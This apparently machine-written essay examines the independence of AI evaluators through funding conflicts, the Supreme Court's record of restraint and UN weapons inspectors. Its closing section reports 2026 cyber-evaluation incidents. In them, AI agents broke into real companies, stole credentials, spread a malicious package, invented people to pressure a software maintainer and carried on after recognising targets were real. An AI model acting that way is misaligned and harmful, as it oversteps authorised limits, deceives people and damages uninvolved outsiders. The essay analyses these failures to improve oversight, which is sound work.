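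Reputation restrains evaluators only in matters their audience can observe. In *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, Forum AI calls its experts' public standing a "structural safeguard", arguing that people who have spent decades building a name are harder to pressure quietly. The company is describing its own service. Its claim is plausible for a conclusion the expert signs, but much less so for a question she decides not to ask, since readers won't know she considered it.

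### Anthropic's terms for known and new evaluators

Anthropic's publication terms depend on an evaluator's track record with the company. It told Reuters in October 2026 that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. With new firms, it keeps the right to comment on reports and approve them while the firms learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. SecureBio, whose reports need Anthropic's approval, seems to be under the terms for new firms.

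Giving new evaluators stricter terms makes sense for keeping secrets. A new evaluator has no record of discretion, and it has less to lose than an established one because its access is limited and may not continue. The prospect of freer terms gives it a reason to behave well from the start.

Anthropic's right of approval covers the report, so during probation the company can learn how critical a firm is as well as how discreet, and either could affect whether the firm gets better terms. A firm that expects this may write mild reports without being asked, which would leave Anthropic with nothing to veto. New evaluators are also least protected by their reputations, because few people would notice if one were never invited back.

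Anthropic could make its reasons easier to judge by requiring approval only for confidential material and publishing the conditions for ending probation. The most useful evidence would be a case in which a new evaluator started on probation, wrote a severe report, disclosed nothing confidential and then received the freer terms. No such case has been reported yet. METR's experience in 2026 is encouraging, but METR already had a long record with the company.

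### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees loses income as well as access if it offends that developer. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might ask "Is my business going to dry up?" after an unfavourable report.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade goes to a company reviewing itself, and the second to a separate team under the same management. The third goes to a separate organisation paid by the company it examines, which is how most third-party audits of algorithms work today. The highest goes to an auditor who is appointed and paid by someone other than that company and has enforceable rights of access. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 fall short of the highest grade because developers will commission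 them, as MINT Research explains.

METR does not fit neatly on this scale because it has the financial independence of the top grade but lacks the access, with no enforceable right to enter a developer's offices. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of the leading developers. Its funding comes mainly from gifts by foundations and individuals, and it has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. Following its standard policy, it took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry.

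Donors have made this policy affordable. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million in funding from a group that brings together large gifts. CNBC reported that in August 2026 METR announced it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The comparison exaggerates the growth if donors will pay those commitments over several years. Even so, METR could probably survive losing any one developer's goodwill.

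METR still accepts what it calls significant free tokens from the companies it examines. Tokens are the units of text by which developers charge for using their models, and METR uses them for its own research as well as for evaluations. With enough donations, it could buy tokens instead. Access to an unreleased model is harder to replace, because only the developer can provide it.

Donors can have conflicts of interest too. Bak-Coleman traced how billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators. He anticipated the reply that some of them had transferred their shares to charitable vehicles, and argued that the public will judge the funding structure as well as anyone's intentions. A donor with shares in a developer might prefer reassuring results, while one who fears a catastrophe might prefer alarming ones. An evaluator that depends on both may face less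 pressure in either direction than one with a single kind of donor.

### Evaluators that also sell products

Some evaluators hope to sell developers other things besides evaluations. Accenture, whose AI business Faculty works inside Anthropic, also promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how well models do professional tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. Its investors will want it to find customers, and AI companies are obvious candidates.

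*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares evaluators' position with that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Enron collapsed in 2001 after concealing its debts, and Andersen collapsed the next year. The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo argued in 1981 that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones, because they depend little on any one client and could lose the others in a scandal. Andersen had much to lose, but the partners in charge of the Enron account depended on that client far more than the firm did.

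Research on larger numbers of auditors is less discouraging. In 2002, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam studied how often auditors warned that a struggling company might not survive. They found no significant link between those warnings and the fees auditors earned from the company for other services, and suggested that auditors feared lawsuits and damage to their reputation more than the loss of fees. Those fears are less likely to outweigh the loss of business for AI evaluators. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so any one can be a large part of an evaluator's business, and nobody has established how far investors or the public could sue an evaluator over a bad report.

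An evaluator may also have a tie to its client's competitor. A rival's investment could tempt an evaluator to be too harsh or to pass on secrets. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and that Goodfire now assesses OpenAI, but adds that public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 prohibits a developer from controlling its own evaluator but does not expressly prohibit control by a rival. It would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it.

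### Influence and the opportunity for it

The Goodfire investment, the donors' shareholdings and Accenture's business with Anthropic all create opportunities for influence, but nobody has shown that any of them changed a finding.

*AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reported that Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, did not reveal until 20 December 2024 that OpenAI had supported the creation of FrontierMath, Epoch's set of expert-level mathematics problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure. The funder's terms kept relevant information from readers, but this does not show that OpenAI influenced a problem or a score.

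Influence on a single report is very hard to prove, because nobody can see what the evaluator would have written without ties to the company. It is easier to detect across many reports. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, reviewed research on drug and medical device studies and found that those sponsored by the manufacturer reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than others. Some of the gap may exist because companies sponsor research on products they already expect to succeed, but it is large enough to be a good reason to worry about sponsorship even when each study looks sound.

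AI evaluation has produced too few comparable reports for a similar count. A smaller test may soon be possible, since Anthropic pays Faculty but not METR, and both work inside the company. If they separately examined the same safeguards and the paid evaluator was consistently more favourable, that would be some evidence that payment matters. A single disagreement would show very little, because the two organisations also differ in expertise and history.

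### Pooled and independent funding

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie calculated that this would be about $10 million to $50 million for companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent non-profit would run the fund and set eligibility rules. Assessors would move on from a company after a fixed period and have a protected way to report interference.

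*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), AVERI's founding framework, likewise recommends that auditors move away from direct financial dependence on the companies they audit before the field grows much larger. It also recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a ban on lead auditors holding shares in the company they audit. An experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays auditors can work, at least as part of a wider package of changes.

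In the repeated-dealings model, pooled funding makes it easier for evaluators to publish unwelcome findings, but it also weakens the deterrent against breaches. Suppose half of v is the developer's fee, and a fund now guarantees that income whether or not this developer grants access. The evaluator then has only 0.5 to lose in each period. If the developer would retaliate half the time, an unwelcome finding needs to be worth only 2.25, instead of 4.5, for the evaluator to publish it. But at a detection rate of one half, the largest breach that the threat of losing access deters also falls from 4.5 to 2.25. A fund that frees evaluators to criticise should therefore also pay for better checks on how they use their access, or be ready to stop paying those who misuse it.

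The fund's effect depends largely on who controls it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the largest AI developers, could start it. The Forum's members compete, but they might all prefer lenient assessors, and a company that disliked the fund's choices could stop contributing.

Congress solved part of this problem for the FDA in 1992 by requiring drug companies to pay fees regardless of what the agency decided about their products. The companies still gained some influence, because Congress has to renew the fees every five years and the FDA negotiates its performance targets with the industry before each renewal. In 2008, Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the deadlines attached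 to the fees affected the agency's work even though no company was paying for a particular decision.

None of these funding arrangements gives an evaluator the right to enter a developer's offices or test an unreleased model. A developer could pay its full share into the fund and then refuse the assessor the fund had chosen. To prevent this, companies that join could agree in advance to admit any qualified assessor the fund selects and to take any objection, such as a conflict of interest, to someone outside the company.

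## Judges and weapons inspectors: two records of restraint by custom

AI evaluators can lose access, fees or donations if they offend the wrong people. Justices of the US Supreme Court have much less to lose. They serve for life, Congress may not cut their pay, and it has never removed one from office. If they strike down a law as unconstitutional, legislators who disagree must amend the Constitution or wait for new justices. Even so, many American lawyers have believed that justices have a professional duty to use this power rarely, so their record is a test of whether custom can restrain personal conviction. The UN inspectors who searched Iraq for weapons in the 1990s also had wide powers, but many were on loan from governments with their own plans for Iraq. Their record tests whether custom can restrain the demands of a second employer.

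### Thayer's clear-mistake rule

James Bradley Thayer, a Harvard law professor, gave judicial self-restraint its best-known form in an 1893 article. According to *The Lost History of Judicial Restraint* (Webb, 2024), advocates of restraint have treated the article as their main authority ever since, although Thayer presented his rule as existing American practice. *American Constitutionalism* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013) explains that conservative lawyers of the time wanted courts to block new economic regulations. Thayer replied that a court should strike down a law only when the legislature had made a mistake "so clear that it is not open to rational question".

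A judge who follows this rule first decides whether she thinks the law conflicts with the Constitution. If so, she asks whether a reasonable legislator could disagree. Suppose she is 70% sure that the Constitution forbids a new tax. She would normally strike the tax down, but under Thayer's rule she upholds it, because a reasonable legislator could take the other view.

Thayer argued that legislatures deserve this respect because they have to interpret the Constitution before passing any law, and because many of its provisions allow more than one reading. He also thought legislators would take less care if they expected judges to correct them.

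In 1943, the Supreme Court struck down a West Virginia rule that made schoolchildren salute the flag. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who was Jewish, opened his dissent by recalling that he belonged to a persecuted minority, and wrote that he personally agreed with the majority's views. He voted to uphold the rule anyway, because he thought a reasonable legislature could have adopted it and believed his office did not allow him to strike it down based on his own views.

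### Posner's account of the decline

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and legal scholar, argued in a 2012 article that Thayer's kind of restraint rose quickly, lasted for decades and then died. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, each of Thayer's followers changed the doctrine. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that legislatures were entitled to pass foolish laws. Justice Louis Brandeis wanted states to be free to experiment, but he also used restraint to keep his more conservative colleagues from deciding issues he expected to lose. Frankfurter had great faith in legislatures and in government by experts.

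In a 2010 lecture summarised in *Posner* (Williams 2010), Posner gave three reasons for the decline. First, the doctrine had weak foundations, since Thayer was only guessing that deference would make legislators more careful. Second, Earl Warren's liberal Supreme Court struck down many state laws in the 1950s and 1960s, and conservatives responded by building activist courts of their own. Third, scholars developed theories that were supposed to give judges the correct answer to constitutional questions, such as originalism, which holds that the Constitution keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted. A judge who believes she has the correct answer has little reason to defer to a legislature that disagrees.

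Snyder (2014), in *The Former Clerks Who Nearly Killed Judicial Restraint*, describes how the custom passed between generations. In the 1950s, law professors at Harvard and Yale, several of them Frankfurter's former students or clerks, taught that courts should give careful reasons and leave most decisions to other institutions. One student recalled that at Harvard, "Felix Frankfurter was God." But many of the students who clerked at the Supreme Court and became professors in the 1960s and early 1970s, including Posner, rejected what they had learned. Frankfurter retired in 1962, and Alexander Bickel, the leading younger defender of restraint, died in 1974 at 49. Snyder's history explains why professors stopped teaching restraint, but it is weaker evidence about why justices stopped practising it, because the justices of the 1970s had mostly finished law school before the new theories appeared.

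Two Stanford law professors replied to Posner's lecture. Pamela Karlan thought restraint survived in some areas, such as appeals in death penalty cases. She also mentioned a senator who supported a bill on the rights of Guantanamo detainees and soon afterwards asked the courts to strike it down, the kind of carelessness Thayer had feared. Larry Kramer said liberals and conservatives both still called for restraint when it suited them. *Failed Idea of Judicial Restraint*, a 2023 article, similarly calls restraint "a slippery admonition". If Kramer is right, justices' votes on laws they dislike are better evidence of their restraint than what they say about it.

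### Votes on laws the justices disliked

In *Was There Ever Such a Thing as Judicial Self-Restraint?*, Epstein and Landes (2012) examined 647 cases in which the Supreme Court considered whether a federal law was constitutional. The cases ran from the 1937 term to the 2009 term and included 5,565 votes by 44 justices. The Court struck down the law, at least in part, in 119 cases (18%).

The Court struck down five of the 174 laws it reviewed between 1937 and 1952, or about 3%, and 114 of the 473 it reviewed from 1953 to 2009, or 24%.

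A low rate of striking down laws does not by itself establish restraint, because liberal justices may have liked the laws that liberal Congresses passed. Epstein and Landes therefore classified each law as liberal or conservative. They counted a law as conservative if, for example, the Court struck it down for discriminating against gay people. Between 1937 and 1952, when Democratic presidents had appointed most of the justices, the Court upheld all 115 liberal laws it reviewed. But it also upheld 54 of the 59 conservative ones, which is much harder to explain by political agreement.

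Epstein and Landes then compared how often each justice voted to strike down the two kinds of law. The table shows some of their results.

| Justice | Years on the Court | Conservative laws struck down | Liberal laws struck down | All laws struck down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurter | 1939–1962 | 27% | 18% | 22% |
| Douglas | 1939–1975 | 80% | 17% | 51% |
| Jackson | 1941–1954 | 41% | 35% | 38% |
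| Rutledge | 1943–1949 | 52% | 0% | 19% |
| Harlan | 1955–1971 | 25% | 21% | 24% |
| Marshall | 1967–1991 | 68% | 4% | 48% |
| Thomas | 1991– | 25% | 66% | 40% |

Frankfurter and Harlan rarely voted to strike down either liberal or conservative laws, as Thayer would have wanted. Jackson voted to strike down many laws but showed little political preference. Rutledge's overall rate was even lower than Frankfurter's, but only because most of the laws he reviewed were liberal. He voted to strike down about half of the conservative ones. Epstein and Landes call such judges opportunistic restraintists because they defer mainly when they agree with the law.

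Of the 18 justices in the study appointed before Eisenhower's presidency, 13 showed no statistically significant preference between liberal and conservative laws, compared with only seven of the 24 appointed later. Epstein and Landes also ran regressions that controlled for other influences, such as how the lower court had ruled, whether the Court had chosen to hear the case and whether it concerned civil liberties. In a typical civil liberties case, their model gives a very liberal justice a 22% chance of upholding a conservative law and a very conservative justice a 46% chance of upholding a liberal one. They concluded that judicial self-restraint had once existed but had disappeared, as Posner claimed.

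"Disappeared" is a little strong. Marshall and Thomas had some of the clearest political preferences in the study, yet each upheld about a third of the laws he was likely to oppose. Epstein and Landes point out that the Court decided 30% to 40% of its cases unanimously, probably because little was at stake politically. The custom seems to have failed mainly in the cases the justices cared about most.

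### Difficulties with inferring restraint from votes

A justice's vote is not enough to show whether she followed Thayer's rule, because the rule concerns her reasons. A justice who upholds a law may be restraining herself or may think the law is plainly valid, and one who strikes it down may be following Thayer faithfully, because some laws are clear mistakes. Restraint is certain only when a justice votes to uphold a law she believes is unconstitutional, and justices seldom say they are doing this. Epstein and Landes measured political disagreement instead, which is an imperfect substitute because a conservative justice may sincerely think that a liberal law exceeds Congress's powers.

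The mix of cases also affects the rate. Suppose a judge strikes down only laws that are clear mistakes. If she must hear 20 weak challenges and one strong one, she strikes down one law in 21. If she can later choose her cases and hears five weak challenges and five strong ones, she strikes down half, even though her rule is the same. The Supreme Court gained more control over which cases it heard during these decades. Epstein and Landes accounted for how each case reached the Court, but they had no data on the cases it refused to hear.

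Counting the laws struck down, instead of the rate, can give the opposite impression. Whittington (2014) used that count in *The Least Activist Supreme Court in History?* to argue that the Court under John Roberts, chief justice since 2005, could plausibly be called the most restrained ever. But *Why Does the Supreme Court Uphold So Many Laws?* reports that the Roberts Court reviewed fewer than four federal statutes a year, compared with about nine under his predecessor, William Rehnquist. A court that reviews fewer laws will strike down fewer even if its attitude to them stays the same.

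Some of the measurements are partly circular, because Epstein and Landes explained justices' votes using a political scale based on their votes in other divided cases. They got similar results from newspaper editorials written before each justice joined the Court, and from the party of the appointing president. Epstein and Martin (2012), in *Is the Roberts Court Especially Activist?*, added state and local laws for 1969 to 2009 and found that 18 of 21 justices voted in line with their politics to a statistically significant degree. The later pattern is therefore well supported. The earlier one rests on fewer votes (Brandeis took part in only 31 of the cases), and small numbers make it easier to find no significant preference.

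Even if the justices of the 1940s were restrained, custom may not have been the only cause. In February 1937, President Franklin Roosevelt, angry that the Court had blocked much of his economic programme, proposed adding up to six justices. The Senate rejected the plan, but the justices had seen that politicians could retaliate. Roosevelt then filled the Court with people who thought it had interfered too much, so selection probably contributed to any restraint too. The threat of retaliation explains Frankfurter's record less well, because it had faded long before he retired, and Epstein and Landes found that he voted much the same way under four chief justices.

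For a generation, a custom of restraint probably kept some judges from ruling by their own convictions, with help from politics and appointments. The custom depended on people like Frankfurter, who were convinced that judges should be restrained, and nobody could enforce it against colleagues who disagreed.

### UNSCOM and its lenders

The UN Security Council created its Special Commission on Iraq, UNSCOM, in April 1991 after the Gulf War. Its mandate was to find Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range over 150 kilometres, see that they were destroyed, and monitor Iraq afterwards. The International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with nuclear weapons. UNSCOM could inspect any site it chose, and its executive chairman reported to the Council.

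UNSCOM had few staff or instruments of its own. Governments lent it weapons experts and usually kept paying them. The United States also provided a U-2 spy plane. Iraq accused some inspectors of spying because they stayed on their own countries' payrolls, according to a Boston Globe article quoted by FAIR, an American media watchdog.

Inspectors relied more on governments as Iraq became better at hiding things. Time reported that Scott Ritter, a leading inspector and former US Marine, persuaded Israel's intelligence agency to provide scanners that could pick up the radio and mobile phone conversations of Iraqi security units. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq in backpacks. By the end of 1997, UNSCOM's leaders thought this was becoming too dangerous, and the interceptions were producing more material than they could easily handle. According to Vest and Madsen (1999), the United States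 took control of UNSCOM's intelligence operation in spring 1998 or possibly earlier.

Iraq meanwhile stopped cooperating with UNSCOM in October 1998. UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors in December, and American and British aircraft then bombed Iraq for four days. The inspectors never returned, as the Council on Foreign Relations recounts.

On 6 January 1999, the Washington Post reported that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had obtained what he considered convincing evidence that inspectors had helped collect intelligence for American efforts to undermine the Iraqi government (Gellman 1999). The Boston Globe published a similar story the same day. American officials acknowledged eavesdropping but said they had done it with UNSCOM to discover how Iraq was concealing weapons.

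On 2 March, Gellman (1999) reported a second operation, in which American intelligence services had for three years placed agents and equipment in UN inspection teams, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The technicians who installed and ran the equipment had hidden antennas in it to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* points out that this operation, unlike the first, was designed to gather information unrelated to UNSCOM's mandate.

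It is harder to say whether the acknowledged eavesdropping exceeded the mandate. An article republished by Global Policy Forum gave the inspectors' defence that they had targeted Iraqi security units because those units controlled and hid the banned weapons. The same units protected Saddam Hussein, so a conversation about moving documents could also reveal where he was. UNSCOM could have a good reason to record the conversation, and the United States could then use the recording to choose targets. UNSCOM needed an enforceable rule about what governments could do with the information afterwards, because a rule about what inspectors may collect would not have prevented this.

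Vest and Madsen noted that press accounts disagreed about which agencies had taken part and how. The New York Times described a single CIA spy who installed an automatic listening device, while Time described several military intelligence officers planting bugs. When CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported the second story, a White House spokesman insisted that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not say whether UNSCOM had been told. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials and secret documents. It is also uncertain how much damage the reports did. Vest and Madsen thought they ended UNSCOM, but Iraq had already shut the inspectors out, so the reports probably did more to prevent UNSCOM's return than to cause its departure.

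Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, told Swedish radio in 2002 that the United States had pressed for information outside the inspectors' task, including Hussein's whereabouts. A chairman can refuse a request like that, but he cannot stop borrowed technicians from doing something he doesn't know about. The technicians who hid the antennas were also disciplined professionals, presumably following orders from the employer who paid them and would decide their next posting. UNSCOM's culture could do little to restrain people who belonged to another organisation.

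### What UNMOVIC changed

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, UNMOVIC. France, Russia and China abstained, according to the Washington Institute. The resolution required UNMOVIC's staff to be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government. They were to come from as many countries as possible. The UN paid them from a small share of the revenue from the Iraqi oil sales it supervised.

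Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had led the International Atomic Energy Agency, became executive chairman in 2000. Because Iraq did not admit inspectors for more than two years, he had time to train several hundred people. They studied weapons, inspection methods, Iraqi history and culture, and their duties as UN staff.

Blix still wanted intelligence from governments about where to look, because they had satellites and informants that UNMOVIC lacked. But he insisted that UNMOVIC give them nothing in return except what it reported to the Security Council. He put one official in charge of contacts with intelligence agencies, so that individual inspectors would have no reason to deal with their own countries' services.

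UNMOVIC worked in Iraq from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003. It conducted 731 inspections at 411 sites and supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range. Its reports gave neither side what it wanted. In January, Blix told the Security Council that Iraq had not genuinely accepted disarmament. In February, he questioned an American interpretation of satellite photographs. In March, shortly before the United States and its allies invaded, he asked for more months of inspections. American investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

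No operation like the hidden antennas has come to light in UNMOVIC. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because UNMOVIC spent less than four months in Iraq, and the operation inside UNSCOM had reportedly lasted three years before the press exposed it. UNMOVIC also still relied on governments in some of the ways UNSCOM had, including for American U-2 flights. The changes did not persuade Hussein, who in January 2003 accused the new inspectors of intelligence work too.

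The one-way rule gave governments less reason to share their best information, since they got nothing back, and Blix complained in December 2002 that he was not receiving enough. He later said that inspectors had found anything relevant at only three of the sites suggested by intelligence agencies, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. In that case the information he did receive was less useful than it had seemed, so UNMOVIC may not have lost much by refusing to give information in return.

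### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, relies less on inspectors' loyalty. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit military sites and commercial chemical plants, whose owners have secrets unrelated to weapons. The negotiators therefore wrote limits on the inspectors into the treaty.

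The limits are strictest for challenge inspections, which one member state can request if it suspects another of cheating. Inspectors must use only the methods they need to settle the stated concern. They may not seek or record clearly unrelated information, or keep irrelevant material they collect by accident. Nationals of the requesting state cannot join the team, which makes it less likely that an inspector is also working for that state.

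The inspected state can then negotiate what the inspectors see, in a procedure called managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask that a chemical test report only whether a banned substance is present, so that the inspectors don't learn a company's formula. It may also offer random access, in which the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings to enter. If they choose five of a plant's 20 similar buildings, they have a one in four chance of entering any particular one, so the owner keeps most of its privacy but risks discovery if it hides anything.

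A state that restricts access in these ways must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden object or room is unrelated to the suspected violation. Without this obligation, states could easily use managed access to block an inspection. A state that covers a machine might, for example, let inspectors measure it through the cover or examine the pipes that lead to it.

The convention's confidentiality rules still apply after the visit. Staff see information only if they need it for their work, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the OPCW. The OPCW's head can discipline staff who break the rules and waive their immunity from prosecution.

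No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the most detailed version of these rules has been tried only in exercises. The OPCW has carried out thousands of routine inspections under related confidentiality rules. Some countries have added their own limits. The United States, for instance, does not allow inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis.

In 2019, documents from the OPCW's investigation of an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, leaked to the public despite the confidentiality rules. They included an engineering assessment whose conclusions differed from the OPCW's published findings. An OPCW-commissioned inquiry concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had broken their duty of confidentiality. The OPCW's head said the two could not accept that the evidence did not support their views, while their defenders said the organisation had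 suppressed legitimate dissent. On either account, people who believed the official report was wrong broke a secrecy agreement.

### Comparison with AI evaluators

Supreme Court justices resemble AI evaluators who joined the field because they fear a catastrophe. Both have strong views about the matters they judge, and outsiders struggle to tell their professional judgements from their personal ones. Posner's point about theory also applies to evaluators. An evaluator has some reason to respect the limits of her task if she is unsure how dangerous a model is, but she may see those limits as an obstacle if she feels certain. If the field's teachers and senior staff came to see scope agreements as a company trick, a new generation could abandon the custom as quickly as Frankfurter's students did.

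But Thayer's main argument does not apply to AI companies. He wanted judges to defer to legislatures because legislatures were elected and the Constitution had given them the decision. An AI company has no such claim to deference on safety. An evaluator has good reasons to honour the agreed scope and keep the company's secrets, but no good reason to adopt a clear-mistake rule for her findings. If she reported a danger only when no rational person could deny it, she would not be fulfilling her mandate. People outside the company might also never learn of the danger, whereas elected politicians still make the decision when judges do too little.

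UNSCOM's experience is most relevant to evaluators who have another employer, or expect to have one. A researcher who hopes for a job at the company she is assessing has the same kind of divided loyalties as a seconded intelligence officer, though weaker. Government evaluators are perhaps closer to UNSCOM. If a state institute discovers how to break the safeguards of a foreign company's model, its own country's intelligence agencies may want the method. The institute could adopt something like Blix's one-way rule, but the rule would be hard to apply when the same government pays the institute's staff.

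Borrowed tools pose a similar problem. UNSCOM could not fully check the equipment it borrowed, because the lenders understood it better than the inspectors did. An evaluator who used one developer's model to analyse a rival's confidential records would have to trust the first developer not to look at them. Company-issued devices and escorts protect against this, but they let the inspected company see the evaluator's work, which UNSCOM would never have accepted from Iraq.

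UNSCOM's inspectors also differed from AI evaluators in how they gained access. The Security Council imposed them on a defeated country and could threaten force when Iraq refused access, whereas developers mostly admit evaluators by choice. Governments also had a military use for what the inspectors learned, while the known temptations for AI evaluators are mainly commercial or political. The Iraqi case is therefore a better guide to what a powerful second employer can do than to how often evaluators will have one.

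Researchers can study the Supreme Court because it publishes its decisions and records how each justice voted. AI evaluators leave no comparable record of the leads they noticed and chose not to follow. An evaluation team could keep one by noting each lead outside its scope, whom it asked for permission, and what it did next. After enough evaluations, a researcher could compare how the team handled leads that suited its own beliefs with how it handled those that did not, much as Epstein and Landes compared votes on liberal and conservative laws.

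## Tests that affect people outside the test

In 2026, several AI evaluators exceeded their mandates without meaning to, unlike the technicians who deliberately exceeded UNSCOM's by hiding antennas in its equipment. The evaluators' task was to measure how well AI agents could hack, but they set up the tests in ways that let the agents attack people and companies with no connection to the work. Evaluators can exceed a mandate in this way even if they don't want a larger budget or a more important role.

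### The AI Security Institute's July test

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for hacking exercises. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the Institute gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the filters developers use to block dangerous hacking, to see the most each model could do.

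In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions in total that affected or targeted real people and organisations without AISI's approval. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

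Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of 44. These rates are less informative than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the actions came from a single agent's long effort.

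The evaluators' choices explain much of this, but not all of it. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but left out what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents overstepped in other runs even though they had the instructions they needed.

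AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned actions, and ended all the runs within an hour. The software developer Simon Willison called the agents' behaviour "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had combined open internet access with disabled filters. AISI says it had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reassess it soon enough as models improved. Evaluators commonly allowed open internet access and disabled filters, so following common practice contributed to the overreach in this case.

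### Irregular and the four developers

The company Irregular builds test environments and runs hacking tests for the leading AI developers. Some of its tests were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic discovered this when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted it to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, the earliest in April, its models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The prompt had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and wrote that neither company had known about the open connection.

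The three models involved behaved differently:

- Opus 4.7 had the task of attacking a fictional company whose name matched a real website. In four runs, it took credentials from the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. Its written reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, but it carried on.
- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Its reasoning had noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation.
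- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic thought the pattern was consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautioned that three uncontrolled incidents could not establish this. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developer intends. In a September assessment, it put more of the blame on the models, writing that its pre-release audits had given it no warning of "misalignment of this severity".

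Three other developers reported breaches during Irregular's tests. An OpenAI model exploited a real website whose address matched the name of the test's fictional target. Meta said one of its models had exploited a security flaw in an outside company's service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). In May, Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems (The Business Times, *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*). It guessed a password for one and found credentials for the other two in public online repositories. Google said the model stopped in all three cases.

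Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to one scenario, in which a model helps a malicious employee reach sensitive data. Irregular's staff normally check that an invented company name does not belong to a real company, but this time they missed a little-known website. The models' instructions included the addresses of the simulated targets, but a few models went to the real site.

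This account fits the breaches that began with a shared name. It fits less well with Anthropic's account, which describes a different fictional scenario in each of its three incidents. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* pointed out that Irregular had not disclosed the total number of incidents. Outsiders also had to wait for the developers to disclose the breaches. Irregular said it had told all of them by late July, but Google did not confirm its breaches until 18 September, seven weeks later, as Constantin (2026) noted in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

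Nobody noticed the earliest breaches for about three months. The first two victims that Anthropic reached had not detected them either. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of one in 10,000, someone who read 500 random transcripts would have about a 5% chance of finding an incident, and would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance.

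It is easier to catch this problem by watching where the traffic goes than by using software to look for attacks in the transcripts, because the transcripts are full of attacks that the evaluators asked for. If a test is supposed to have no internet access, any connection to an outside address is a fault, whatever the agent is using it for.

### Who had authorised the risk to outsiders

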